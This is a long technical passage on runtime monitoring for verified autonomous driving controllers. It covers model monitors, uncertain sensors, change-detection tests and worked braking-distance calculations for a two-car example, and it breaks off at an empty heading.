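The distance equation in the leader's monitor is too strict. Suppose the leader is travelling at 20 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² for a quarter of a second, and then coasts for another quarter. It never exceeds its limit, and its final speed of 18 m/s is well within the permitted range. It covers 4.75 m while braking and 4.5 m while coasting, or 9.25 m in all. The equation requires (20 + 18) × 0.5/2 = 9.5 m, so the monitor reports a violation even though the driver did nothing the designer meant to exclude.

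The mistake is in the model, which lets the leader choose only once per cycle. Prebet and colleagues avoid it in their highway model by letting the other car choose a new acceleration at any moment, while the protected car's controller need only run once every T seconds.

If acceleration can vary, no single solution of the motion exists to put into the monitor, but the limits on acceleration still imply limits on distance. After s seconds the leader's speed is at least v − Bs and at most v + As. Adding up the distance over the cycle gives

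vt − ½Bt² ≤ x⁺ − x ≤ vt + ½At²

and these bounds replace the equation. In the example they run from 9 to 10.4 m, so the leader that covered 9.25 m passes. (If the leader could stop within the cycle, the lower bound is v²/(2B), its shortest stopping distance.)

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) applies the same idea to motions whose equations have no convenient solution. It replaces the exact motion with a region that the motion provably cannot leave, and the monitor accepts any measurement in that region. This is sound only if the safety proof still holds when the system may move anywhere in the region.

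The bounds on the leader's speed and distance are sufficient, though looser than they need to be. For example, a leader that ends at 18 m/s can only have covered between 9.18 and 9.82 m. The follower's safety depends only on the leader's earliest possible stopping point, x + v²/(2B), never moving backward. That point stays where it was if the new speed and distance are both at their lower bounds, and moves forward if either is larger.

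### Uncertain sensors and disturbed actuators

The monitor described so far treats measurements as exact. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper allows a sensor to be wrong by up to a known amount Δ. Its monitor checks whether *some* true value within Δ of the first reading could have led, under the model, to a true value within Δ of the second. For the leader's speed, this widens the permitted range by 2Δ at each end.

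With Δ = 0.2 m/s, the leader's measured speed may fall by up to 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 m/s in half a second. As long as the sensor meets its specification, the monitor never flags a leader that stays within the braking limit, but it can miss real violations. For example, if the leader brakes from 20 m/s at a steady 9 m/s², the half-second readings could be 19.8, 15.4, 11.0, 6.6 and 2.2 m/s. Every reading is within 0.2 m/s of the true speed and every drop is exactly 4.4 m/s, so the monitor reports no violation even as the leader brakes almost to a standstill.

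Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the same weakness with an aircraft that measures an intruder's speed. Their model assumes this speed is constant, so two successive readings can differ by at most 2Δ. If the true speed drifts slowly, every pair of successive readings can still pass the check.

Their remedy is to keep a running interval of possible true values. At each reading, the monitor uses the model to project the old interval forward and keeps only the part consistent with the new reading. If nothing remains, no history the model permits could have produced the readings.

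The same method catches the braking leader:

| Time | Reading | Speeds that fit the reading | Speeds the model allows | Speeds that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19.8 m/s | 19.6 to 20.0 | – | 19.6 to 20.0 |
| 0.5 s | 15.4 m/s | 15.2 to 15.6 | 15.6 to 21.5 | 15.6 only |
| 1.0 s | 11.0 m/s | 10.8 to 11.2 | 11.6 to 17.1 | none |

The monitor reports a violation after one second. Mitsch and Platzer's safety theorem covers running estimates whose interval never widens, as in the flight example. The leader's interval must widen in each cycle to allow for anything the driver might do, so a designer would need a further proof before relying on the monitor for safety.

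A satisfied monitor gives a weaker guarantee about the true state when sensors are uncertain, because some of the values that fit the readings may be unsafe. The controller must therefore choose actions that are safe for *every* value within the uncertainty. In the two-car example, the follower has to assume that a leader measured at 20 m/s is travelling at 19.8 m/s. This reduces the leader's calculated stopping distance from 25 m to 24.5 m and increases the required gap from 18.3 m to 18.8 m.

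Mitsch and Platzer treat disturbed actuators similarly. The follower may command braking of 6 m/s² but achieve slightly less because its wheels slip. The monitor can't measure the actual braking, so it checks whether some value within the allowed disturbance explains the change in speed. This check helps distinguish a weakness in the protected car from a violation by another agent.

For any unmeasured quantity, the monitor passes if and only if at least one permitted value is consistent with the sensor readings. The leader's monitor, from which the acceleration a was removed, is an example. When it passes, the measured speeds show that the leader's average acceleration was within limits, but its acceleration may still have been outside them at some instants.

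Removing hidden quantities can produce very large formulas. For a ground robot with uncertain sensors, the monitor grew from 513 operators to 10,980. The removal took 1,142 seconds, but it happens before the robot moves.

The finished formula still uses real numbers with unlimited precision, which no processor can handle directly. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) therefore built *VeriPhy*, a chain of verified tools that turns a proved model and its monitors into an executable program, and tested the result on commercially available robot hardware.

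### From games to monitors

Mitsch and Platzer built ModelPlex for hybrid systems, which have no second player. In a safety game, safety depends on the controller choosing well. In *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, Bohrer and Platzer (2020) noted that the tools for games were far behind those for systems, and gave a way to turn a game into a system that ModelPlex could in principle handle.

Bohrer and Platzer's conversion needs both the game and a winning strategy for it. The conversion replaces each of the controller's choices with the action the strategy prescribes and leaves the opponent's choices open. They prove that the resulting system keeps the property that the strategy achieved in the game.

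They use the example of a cart on a line. Demon stands on the left and applies a force L of either −1 or 1. Angel stands on the right, sees Demon's choice and applies a force R, also −1 or 1. The cart's velocity is L + R, and Angel wants it to stay where it is. Her winning strategy is to choose R = −L. After the conversion, one cycle reads:

(L := −1 ∪ L := 1); R := −L; {x′ = L + R}

The symbol ∪ now marks an open choice in a system. The example's limits on the cart's position are left out here. The resulting monitor is (L⁺ = −1 or L⁺ = 1) and R⁺ = −L⁺ and x⁺ = x. Its first part checks the opponent, Demon. If Demon pushes with a force of 2, he breaks the rules and forfeits the game, but the cart still moves. The conversion turns that forfeit into a failed check.

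A game can be converted to a system only once someone has found a strategy, because games can express more than systems can. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that the two are equally expressive if players may stop a continuous motion only at times that are rational numbers.

The conversion also makes the monitor too restrictive for a shield, which is supposed to permit as many safe actions as it can. The converted system contains only one strategy, so its controller monitor rejects every other safe action. In their 2025 work on hybrid games, Kabra and colleagues derive a more permissive monitor from the game itself. They attach a formula to each point in the game that describes states from which the controller can still win. The monitor accepts any choice that leads to such a state, and further conditions ensure that the controller always has at least one permitted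 choice. To confirm that the monitor is safe, they let the opponent make all of the controller's choices, within what the monitor permits, and prove that the controller's side still wins.

This monitor covers the controller's choices, so a designer still needs a check on the opponent. That check is easier to derive than a strategy because both players have already moved when a cycle ends, and the check only has to determine whether the rules allowed the observed step. The players' goals don't matter, so the designer can treat every choice in the cycle as open and apply the ModelPlex question directly, as in the derivation for the leader. Such a check would accept a bad move by the controller if the rules allowed it, so it must run alongside the controller monitor.

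### The highway case study

Prebet and colleagues applied these methods to their neural network for highway driving and tried two ways of using the controller monitor. In the first, if the monitor rejects the network's action, a fallback action replaces it. In the second, called justified speculative control, the shield picks the permitted action with the highest network score. Neither version crashed behind the hard-braking leader, and both earned the same average reward there.

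Justified speculative control normally uses a model monitor too, but unusually, it uses the monitor to decide when to lift the shield's restrictions. While the world fits the model, the shield restricts the network to safe actions. If the monitor reports a violation, the shield stops restricting the network, because the proof no longer applies. For a car in traffic, this removes the protection just when another driver does something unexpected, so a designer who reuses the method has to make the monitor trigger a fallback instead.

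The simulator differed so much from the model that the full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most situations. One reason was that the simulator used Euler's method, which calculates motion in small steps and gives slightly wrong distances when a car brakes. In tests of their second network, Prebet and colleagues found 221 crashes that happened even when the car made an emergency stop, although the proof rules out such crashes. They examined one of these crashes more closely, and it disappeared when they used smaller steps.

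They therefore relaxed the model monitor so that it checks only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. This is one of the late checks that Mitsch and Platzer warned against. In the two-car example, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 19 m, and the leader starts to brake at 9 m/s² while the follower holds its speed. With exact measurements every 0.1 s, the leader's own monitor reports a violation at the first measurement, but the invariant stays true for 0.48 s. By then the gap has shrunk to 18 m, and full braking by the follower no longer guarantees safety, even if the leader returns to the permitted 8 m/s².

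The relaxed check ignores violations that don't matter, such as hard braking by a leader 200 m ahead. But the tests of driving behind ordinary and hard-braking traffic were not designed to include a leader that exceeds the model's limits, so the absence of crashes is not evidence that the relaxed check would report such a leader in time.

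## Telling a real violation from sensor noise

With exact measurements, a monitor can report within a tenth of a second that a leader is braking at 9 m/s². Real sensors make errors, and braking is especially hard to measure because a car usually has to estimate another vehicle's acceleration from changes in its measured speed, which turns small errors in speed into large errors in acceleration. If the monitor reports every estimate above the limit, it will raise many false alarms. Waiting for more evidence reduces these but delays reports of real violations.

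### Speed readings and alarm thresholds

Suppose each reading of the leader's speed has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, so that about two-thirds of readings fall within 0.2 m/s of the true speed. The errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent of each other. To estimate acceleration, the monitor subtracts one reading from a later one and divides by the time T between them. Both readings contribute an error, so the standard deviation of the estimate is

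√2 × 0.2 / T

This is 2.8 m/s² for readings 0.1 s apart, more than a third of the assumed braking limit of 8 m/s², and 0.57 m/s² for readings 0.5 s apart.

Suppose a violating leader brakes at a steady 9.5 m/s². The monitor has to distinguish it from a leader that brakes at exactly 8 m/s², which the model allows. The table gives the chance that a single estimate for the permitted leader exceeds the alarm threshold.

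| Time between readings | Error in acceleration | False alarms, threshold 8.75 m/s² | False alarms, threshold 9.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.8 m/s² | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 s | 0.57 m/s² | 9% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 s | 0.28 m/s² | 0.4% | almost none |

A threshold of 8.75 is halfway between the two cars' true values, so missed violations and false alarms are equally likely, at about 9% each with half-second readings. Raising the threshold to 9.5, the violating car's true value, cuts false alarms to 0.4%, but the monitor then misses half the violations because noise is as likely to push the estimate below the threshold as above it.

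With very short windows, even a car that isn't braking triggers alarms. At ten estimates a second and a threshold of 8.75, a leader cruising at constant speed would cause about 36 false alarms an hour. With half-second windows, it would cause practically none.

A longer window delays detection. If the leader goes straight from a steady speed to braking at 9.5 m/s², the half-second average passes 8.75 m/s² only after 0.46 s. The one-second average takes 0.92 s, by which time a leader that started at 20 m/s has lost almost half its speed. Using the readings between the first and last in the window helps a little. With a reading every 0.1 s, fitting a straight line through all six readings in a half-second window reduces the error from 0.57 to 0.48 m/s², and the false alarms at 8.75 m/s² from 9% to 6%.

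When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections. Suppose that out of 1,000 hard stops, 990 are at exactly 8 m/s² and 10 are at 9.5 m/s². With one half-second estimate per stop and a threshold of 8.75 m/s², the monitor catches about nine of the ten violations but also raises about 91 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 9.5 m/s² reduces the false alarms to about four, but the monitor then catches only about five violations. Which threshold is better depends on how disruptive a false alarm is, and so on how drastic the fallback is.

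### Guaranteed intervals

Mitsch and Platzer's running interval avoids false alarms by assuming a hard limit on the sensor's error instead of a standard deviation. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) covers the general technique, set-based state estimation, which guarantees that the true state lies in the computed set as long as noise and disturbance stay within their limits. Kalman filters, a standard probabilistic tracking method, don't guarantee this.

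For one car's speed, the set is an interval. For position, speed and heading together, it is a shape in several dimensions, and computing it exactly can be slow. The comparison describes three kinds of methods that avoid the exact computation. Some treat each reading as a strip of possible states and intersect it with the predicted set. Others avoid intersections by using the readings to correct the predicted set as it moves forward. The third kind tracks a lower and an upper bound for each quantity separately.

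If the set becomes empty, either the leader has broken its limit or the sensor's error has exceeded the limit assumed for it. The error limit is hard to choose because a normally distributed error has no maximum. With a limit of three standard deviations, or 0.6 m/s, about one reading in 370 still falls outside. At ten readings a second, that happens every 37 seconds on average. Each such reading breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, even if it doesn't empty the set. Mitsch and Platzer leave this problem to sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. They expect it to detect faults and correct outliers before the data reaches the monitor.

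A wider error limit also delays detection. In the worst case, the reading at the start of the violation is 0.6 m/s too low and the later one is 0.6 m/s too high. Given the intervals around both readings, the leader can then lose up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 m/s more speed than the braking limit allows before the monitor can prove a violation. A leader that brakes at 9.5 m/s² exceeds the braking limit by 1.5 m/s², so the proof may take 1.6 s. At 9 m/s² it may take 2.4 s, and a leader that started at 20 m/s has stopped by then.

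More sensors can narrow the interval. *Shared Situational Awareness with V2X Communication and Set-membership Estimation* (2023) combines sets from several vehicles and roadside units that observe the same road user. Suppose one vehicle measures the leader's speed at 15.2 m/s and another measures it at 16.0 m/s, each with an error of at most 0.6 m/s. If both error limits hold, the true speed is between 15.4 and 15.8 m/s, an interval a third as wide as either vehicle's own.

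### Sequential tests

A sequential test accepts occasional false alarms and tries to detect a change as soon as possible for a chosen false-alarm rate. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey these tests. The simplest, the Shewhart chart, compares each new observation with a threshold and ignores earlier ones, as the monitor in the table does. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time:

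W = max(0, W_previous + log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

Here x is the new observation, f₀ gives its probability density if nothing has changed, and f₁ gives its density after the change. W rises when x is more likely under f₁ than under f₀ and otherwise falls, but never below zero. The test reports a change when W reaches a threshold.

For the two-car example, let f₀ describe half-second acceleration estimates from a leader braking at 8 m/s², and f₁ those from one braking at 9.5 m/s². Each estimate x then adds about 4.7 × (x − 8.75) to the running sum. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, a threshold of ln n guarantees an average of at least n observations between false alarms. For 1,000 observations, the threshold is about 6.9.

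Suppose the estimates are 9.1, 9.6 and 9.7 m/s². W rises to 1.6, then 5.6, then 10.1, so the test detects a violation at the third estimate. A Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm rate would need a threshold of 9.75 m/s², so it would not flag any of the three.

Xie and colleagues give the average delay of CUSUM as roughly |log α|/D, where α is the false-alarm rate and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how strongly each observation distinguishes the two cases. Here D is 3.5, so CUSUM needs about two estimates, or 1 s. The Shewhart chart needs about three, or 1.5 s.

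According to the review, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. This guarantee covers only the average delay, so any single violation can take longer to detect. The proof also assumes independent observations, but consecutive half-second windows share a reading, and an error in it that raises one estimate lowers the next. Lai extended the theory to dependent observations in 1998, but a designer then has to model the dependence.

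The test is also tuned to one size of violation. A leader that brakes at 9 m/s² adds only about 1.2 to W with each estimate. W would then take about 3 s to reach the threshold, which is longer than the leader takes to stop from 20 m/s. If the leader brakes at 8.5 m/s², W falls on average, and the test may never detect the violation.

Lowering the threshold makes detection faster but increases false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with 500 normal observations followed by a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift after 60 more observations. With a threshold of 1, it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

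For a given false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart maximizes the chance of detecting a change at the first observation after it occurs. This simpler test therefore suits a leader that hits an obstacle and stops abruptly, and a designer could reasonably run both tests.

### Four drives near Munich

Koschi and Althoff recorded how often ordinary traffic failed their checks. On a Wednesday afternoon in March 2019, their test car drove a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich four times, on urban and rural roads with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. In each of 29,818 planning steps, the software checked detected road users against the assumed limits and updated any limit that someone appeared to have broken.

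| Assumption | Default | Share updated | Average new value | Highest new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle acceleration | 8 m/s² | 0.03% | 9.5 m/s² | 15.1 m/s² |
| Vehicle speed, as a multiple of the speed limit | 1.2 | 0.21% | 1.43 | 3.36 |
| Vehicles do not reverse | – | 2.01% | – | – |
| Vehicles stay on the mapped road | – | 2.27% | – | – |
| Pedestrian acceleration | 1 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.2 m/s² | 7.4 m/s² |
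| Pedestrian speed | 2 m/s | 5.83% | 3.4 m/s | 6.8 m/s |
| Cyclist acceleration | 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% | 4.6 m/s² | 7.9 m/s² |
| Cyclists stay on the mapped road | – | 31.07% | – | – |

The new values include a small margin above what the car measured, for instance 0.5 m/s² for acceleration.

The percentages are of 90,779 motor vehicles, 15,650 pedestrians and 4,770 cyclists. These are probably sightings, each being one road user in one planning step, because a car could hardly have passed that many separate vehicles in four drives. If so, the 0.03% for motor vehicles is about 27 sightings, or seven per drive, and some may belong to the same event. The 6.91% for pedestrians is over 1,000 sightings, or about 270 per drive, so a car that made an emergency stop at every one would be unusable.

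Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the updates to large measurement errors or missing map data, and the rest to road users who actually broke the assumptions. They don't say how many fall in each group, but some of the extreme measurements are hard to believe. The car measured another vehicle accelerating or braking at 15.1 m/s², about one and a half times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. It also measured a vehicle reversing at about 10 m/s. The checks already ignored apparent reversing slower than 1 m/s, since noise can make a stationary car seem to creep backwards.

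The pedestrian figures are easier to believe, since anyone who runs exceeds the default limits. Missing lanes in the map are a likely cause of the 31% for cyclists, and better speed sensors would not fix that.

The drives therefore give a rate of apparent violations, not of real ones. They also don't show how many real violations the checks missed.

### Tracking confidence in a prediction

Some detectors track how well a model predicts a person's behaviour instead of using a fixed limit. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) does this with Trajectron++, a neural network that uses road users' past motion, their neighbours and a map to predict how they will move. For each future time step, the network gives a most likely action μ, such as an acceleration, and a variance S that expresses its uncertainty.

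Nakamura and Bansal divide the variance by a confidence β, which lies between a chosen minimum and 1. A β of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and a lower β widens the range of actions that the car prepares for.

To set β, the software considers two hypotheses, that confidence should be at its minimum or at 1, and starts with a belief of one half in each. When it observes the driver's action u, it updates each belief by Bayes' rule:

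new belief in β ∝ f(u; μ, S/β) × old belief in β

Here f is the normal density, which measures how well that value of β explains the action. The software rescales the two beliefs to add up to 1, then sets the new β to the average of the two values, weighted by these beliefs. Before each new observation, it moves both beliefs slightly towards one half so that old evidence counts for less.

Suppose the network predicts that a driver will hold his speed, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², but he brakes at 3 m/s². With the minimum confidence at 0.03, the value Nakamura and Bansal used, the low-confidence hypothesis has a standard deviation of 5.8 m/s² and makes the braking about 14 times more likely. After this single action, belief in low confidence rises from 50% to 93%, β falls to about 0.1, and the standard deviation that the car uses roughly triples, from 1 to 3.2 m/s².

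They tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In one, the automated car approaches a junction at 21 m/s as a driver starts a U-turn from the rightmost lane. Trajectron++ at first predicts that the driver will stay still or move off slowly. With confidence tracking, the automated car detects the possible collision 52.46 m before the stop line and stops by braking at 4.2 m/s². Without it, the car detects the possible collision only 10.49 m before the line, about two seconds later, and hits the other car despite braking at the maximum of 10 m/s². In the other scene, where a driver runs a stop sign, the distances are 47.8 m with tracking and 5.83 m without it.

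Two seconds is a large gain, but both scenes are edge cases that Nakamura and Bansal chose because they expected the network to predict poorly. They tuned the minimum confidence by hand to make these two scenes safe without too much caution, and they report no false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. The method also assumes that the car observes the other driver's true action. In the example above, a measurement error of 3 m/s² would reduce confidence as much as real braking, and such errors are common when speed readings are 0.1 s apart.

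Even at minimum confidence, the driver can do something outside the predicted region, so the prediction is not a worst case. For each action, the software keeps only the central 7.5% of the probability, which at minimum confidence extends about half of the network's original standard deviation on each side of the mean. The predicted region is larger than that suggests, because the driver may hold the most extreme remaining action for the full three seconds of the prediction.

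Confidence can also recover before the dangerous manoeuvre ends. In the U-turn scene, it recovered as the network began to predict the rest of the turn correctly. A designer who uses falling confidence as a violation alarm should therefore keep the alarm active until the danger has passed.

One can compute in advance how long a robot's belief about a person takes to settle. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) treats the robot's belief as part of the state, alongside the person's position, and computes which combinations of the two the person's actions can produce, and when. In its example, a robot starts out 90% sure that a pedestrian moves at random, but he actually walks roughly straight ahead. The robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of this. It takes the shortest time if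 he walks exactly straight, and the longest if he keeps veering by 15 degrees, the least typical direction that the model still counts as likely for him. The same calculation could give a worst-case delay for recognizing an erratic pedestrian.

It can't help when none of the hypotheses is true. In another example, the robot assumed that a person was walking to one of two goals, but he walked straight between them. An ordinary Bayesian predictor gave his path too little probability, and the robot collided with him. Bansal and colleagues avoided the collision by using the probabilities only to sort actions into likely and unlikely, then preparing for every likely one.

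### Abnormal behaviour and violations

A surprising action, such as needless hard braking within the 8 m/s² limit, is not always a violation. A car that drives steadily at 130% of the speed limit is predictable but breaks Koschi and Althoff's assumption. Research on abnormal road users mostly looks for surprising behavior.

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) applies CUSUM to the errors of a network that predicts where road users will go. Their earlier paper, *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), assumed a single distribution of normal errors. But errors are usually small on a motorway and large at a busy junction, so no single threshold suits both. The newer detector sorts each error into a low-error or high-error regime and keeps a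 separate sum and threshold for each regime.

In simulated runs where traffic tended to stay in one regime, this cut the average detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 time steps and raised the average time between false alarms from about 1,200 steps to 2,200. Whether the shorter delay is fast enough depends on the length of a step. At two frames per second, the rate of nuScenes, one of the three data sets involved, the delay would be more than five seconds, which is too slow if the leader brakes to a stop in two seconds.

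The detector may also mistake a real violation for an ordinary moment in difficult traffic, because it infers the regime from the same error that it is testing. Guo and Su had to create their abnormal cases by altering recorded paths in physically possible ways, so the results don't show how well the detector recognizes real misbehaviour.

Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, faced the same lack of data. They knew of no public driving data set with labelled anomalies in the tracked motion of individual road users, so they made artificial anomalies. Their network learns what normal motion looks like by filling in hidden parts of recorded tracks, and a separate method then flags tracks that don't resemble the training data. Each track must have at least eight time steps, or about four seconds in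 nuScenes. Fertig and colleagues intend the flagged cases mainly for later analysis, for example by the manufacturer, and the system does not intervene in driving.

Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to detect trouble earlier by using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a driver's goals from observed behaviour. They train their system to detect a deviation as long as possible before it has consequences.

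All these detectors could be useful for triggering more cautious driving, but they can't replace the model monitor, because a low anomaly score doesn't show that the other driver is within the limits on which the safety proof depends.

### Reaction time and rule-keeping

A monitor infers a driver's reaction time from when he begins to respond, and noise also delays its detection of that response. Suppose the protected car brakes and the driver behind responds after 0.8 s by braking at 3 m/s². With half-second windows, the monitor might register braking only when its estimate reaches 1.7 m/s², three standard deviations above zero. The average takes another 0.28 s to reach that value, so his reaction time appears to be 1.08 s. If the model assumes a reaction time of at most 1 s, the monitor reports a false violation. The designer has to add the expected delay to the limit, and real drivers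 who press the brake gradually need a larger allowance.

An alternative is to estimate how far a driver's acceleration differs from what a model of normal driving predicts. *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (2026) does this for a car that has to respond to an automated vehicle changing lanes. The estimated difference grows when the driver should be braking but hasn't started. The estimator runs only while the two cars are interacting and starts from zero each time.

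The bound on the estimator's error shrinks exponentially at a rate λ. The method uses the estimate only after the initial part of the error has fallen to 13.5% of its starting value, which takes 2/λ seconds, or half a second when λ = 4 per second. But the estimate includes the measured speed multiplied by λ, so at this λ a speed error of 0.2 m/s immediately adds an error of 0.8 m/s². A larger λ shortens the wait but amplifies the noise, much like a shorter window.

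Some rule violations are certain before they happen. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at no more than 8 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 8) = 14 m to stop. If it is closer than that to a red light's stop line, it will cross the line, and the monitor can detect this almost a second in advance. The test uses speed and position, which are easier to measure than acceleration. An error of 0.2 m/s in the speed changes the stopping distance by only 0.4 m.

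The monitor could warn earlier by assuming that drivers brake at no more than 4 m/s² when they intend to stop. It would then report the car 28 m before the line, but it would also report every driver who brakes late and hard.

To detect a right-of-way violation, a shield also needs to know who has priority. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor in the boot of automated cars compared the movements of each car and the traffic around it with rules derived from traffic law. The tests used 15 scenarios on real roads, with virtual road users that the software presented to the car as real. More than half of the systems tested failed to give way properly, for example to emergency vehicles or to pedestrians at marked crossings. The results suggest that many driving systems represent other road users as physical objects without recording who has priority. A shield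 built on such a system couldn't check whether another driver had given way.

Since the surrounding traffic was virtual, the monitor did not have to find it with noisy sensors, as it would on an ordinary drive.

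## Working out how much time a detection leaves

A model monitor that needs a second to tell a violation from noise reports the violation a second late. By the time it reports that the leader braked too hard, the gap has already shrunk. The controller's own mistakes don't cause this problem, because the controller monitor can reject a bad command before it takes physical effect.

### Two recoverability theorems

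Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove one theorem for each case. Both theorems use a model in which the controller repeatedly picks an action (ctrl) and then the world moves (plant). J is the loop invariant from the safety proof. The fallback β may take only actions that the verified controller could have chosen.

Greek letters stand for states. ⟦J⟧ is the set of states in which J is true, and ⟦β⟧ is the set of before-and-after pairs that β allows. The signs ⊨ and ⊭ mean that a pair of states passes or fails a check. The first theorem covers a control violation:

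If ω ∈ ⟦J⟧, (ω, μ) ⊭ ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺), (ω, μ̃) ∈ ⟦β⟧ and (μ̃, ν) ∈ ⟦plant⟧, then ν ∈ ⟦J⟧.

The car starts in a state ω that satisfies the invariant J. The controller proposes a command that would lead to μ, and the monitor rejects it. The fallback substitutes its own command, which leads to μ̃. J still holds after any motion the model allows, because the verified controller could have given the same command as the fallback. The fallback and the motion after it therefore make up an ordinary cycle, and every ordinary cycle preserves J.

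The second theorem covers a model violation, with α standing for a whole cycle:

Assume that condition J holds in state ω, and that the model α allows the step from ω to μ but not the step from μ to ν. If the fallback β is run from μ and leads to μ̃, and the plant then moves from μ̃ to ν̃, J also holds in ν̃.

Here the step from ω to μ fitted the model, but the step from μ to ν did not. If the fallback acts from μ, the invariant still holds. But the monitor can't report the violation until the car is in ν, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a fallback that starts there. Mitsch and Platzer state that the fallback would have to step in at the start of the violation.

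The theorem also requires the leader to stay within its braking limit while the fallback acts, because "Plant" contains only motion that the model permits. If the leader keeps braking beyond that limit, the theorem does not apply, even if the follower responds at once.

To stay safe after a real violation, the follower must have set aside margin beforehand. The prediction monitor reserves this margin for deviations of a stated size. Suppose the two cars run on half-second cycles, and the designer allows for a leader that brakes at 9.5 m/s² for one cycle and then returns to 8 m/s². The follower may then hold its speed only if the gap is at least 20.0 m, compared with 18.3 m before. If the designer can't limit the deviation, no margin is large enough. Mitsch and Platzer wrote in 2016 that the fallback can then only reduce the danger as early as possible, without guaranteeing safety.

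### A leader that brakes at 9.5 m/s²

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with the minimum gap of 18.3 m, and the leader brakes at 9.5 m/s² until it stops. The follower brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s reaction time, as the proof prescribes.

- The leader stops after 20²/(2 × 9.5) = 21.1 m, where the model allowed for 25 m.
- The follower needs 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m to stop.
- It has 18.3 + 21.1 = 39.4 m, so it is 3.9 m short.

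The follower hits the stationary leader at about 6.9 m/s (25 km/h), the speed from which it would need another 3.9 m to stop.

Now suppose the follower's brakes can manage 8 m/s² in an emergency. The proof relied on only 6 m/s², so the difference is a reserve. If the follower switches to harder braking at speed w, it shortens its stopping distance by

w²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 8) = w²/48

The follower recovers the missing distance, 3.947 m before rounding, only if w² is at least 48 × 3.947 = 189.5, so it has to switch before its speed falls below 13.8 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², it reaches that speed after 1.04 s, which is 1.54 s after the leader began to brake.

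Those 1.54 seconds have to cover detection, the decision to switch and the time the brakes take to respond. The table uses the detection delays worked out earlier for a leader braking at 9.5 m/s² and assumes the harder braking takes effect immediately.

| Monitor | Harder braking begins after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half-second average, threshold 8.75 m/s² | 0.5 s | Stops with 4.4 m to spare |
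| One-second average, same threshold | 0.92 s | Stops with 2.4 m to spare |
| CUSUM, average delay | 1.0 s | Stops with 2.1 m to spare |
| Shewhart chart, average delay | 1.5 s | Stops with 0.1 m to spare |
| Guaranteed intervals, worst case | 1.6 s | Hits the leader at 1.8 m/s |
| None | Never | Hits the leader at 6.9 m/s |

In the first row, the average passes the threshold after 0.46 s, but the follower is still reacting until 0.5 s. The first two delays don't account for noise, and the next two are averages, so a particular violation may take longer to detect. With the Shewhart chart, the stop would become a collision if the brakes took even a tenth of a second to build up force.

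A smaller violation can end in a harder crash because it can take longer to detect. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s², the follower is only 2.8 m short. But the guaranteed-interval monitor may need 2.4 s to prove this violation, and the leader stops after 2.2 s. The follower may then never switch, and if it doesn't, it hits the leader at 5.8 m/s. At 9.5 m/s², the same monitor reports the violation early enough for the follower to reduce the impact to 1.8 m/s.

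### Spare distance and unused braking

The calculation works for other numbers too. If the follower is the last to stop, it avoids a collision when

m + w²/(2b) − w²/(2b′) > u²/(2B) − u²/(2B′)

Here m is any spare distance beyond the required gap. The follower planned to brake at b and switches to b′ at speed w. The leader started at speed u and brakes at B′, although the model assumed at most B. The left side is the spare distance plus the distance the follower saves by braking harder, and the right side is the distance lost to the violation.

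The detection delay affects w because the follower slows down while braking at only 6 m/s², so harder braking then saves less distance. Using the reserve saves 8.3 m at 20 m/s, 3.9 m at 13.8 m/s and 2.1 m at 10 m/s. Early in the manoeuvre, each extra tenth of a second of delay reduces this saving by about half a metre.

The right side assumes that the violation lasts until the leader stops. If the leader returns to 8 m/s² sooner, the follower loses only the distance used up by then, about 1.7 m in the first half-second and another 1.2 m in the next half-second.

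Detection can't save a follower that has no reserve. If the follower can brake at no more than 6 m/s² and the gap is exactly 18.3 m, the left side is zero. Even a leader that brakes at 8.1 m/s² then causes a collision, at 1.9 m/s, and a monitor with no delay wouldn't help unless the follower could steer away. A shield lets the controller drive in this position if it assumes the follower's full braking and interferes as little as possible.

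A reserve also has a limit. Even with instant detection, the 8.3 m only covers a leader that brakes at up to 12 m/s². A leader that hits a fallen tree and stops dead takes away the whole 25 m, so the follower would need another 16.7 m of reserve.

If the verified controller can brake only at 6 m/s², braking at 8 m/s² does not count as a fallback under the two theorems. The inequality shows that the harder braking works for these two cars, but a designer who wants a machine-checked guarantee has to add it to the model and prove it safe there.

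### The point of no return

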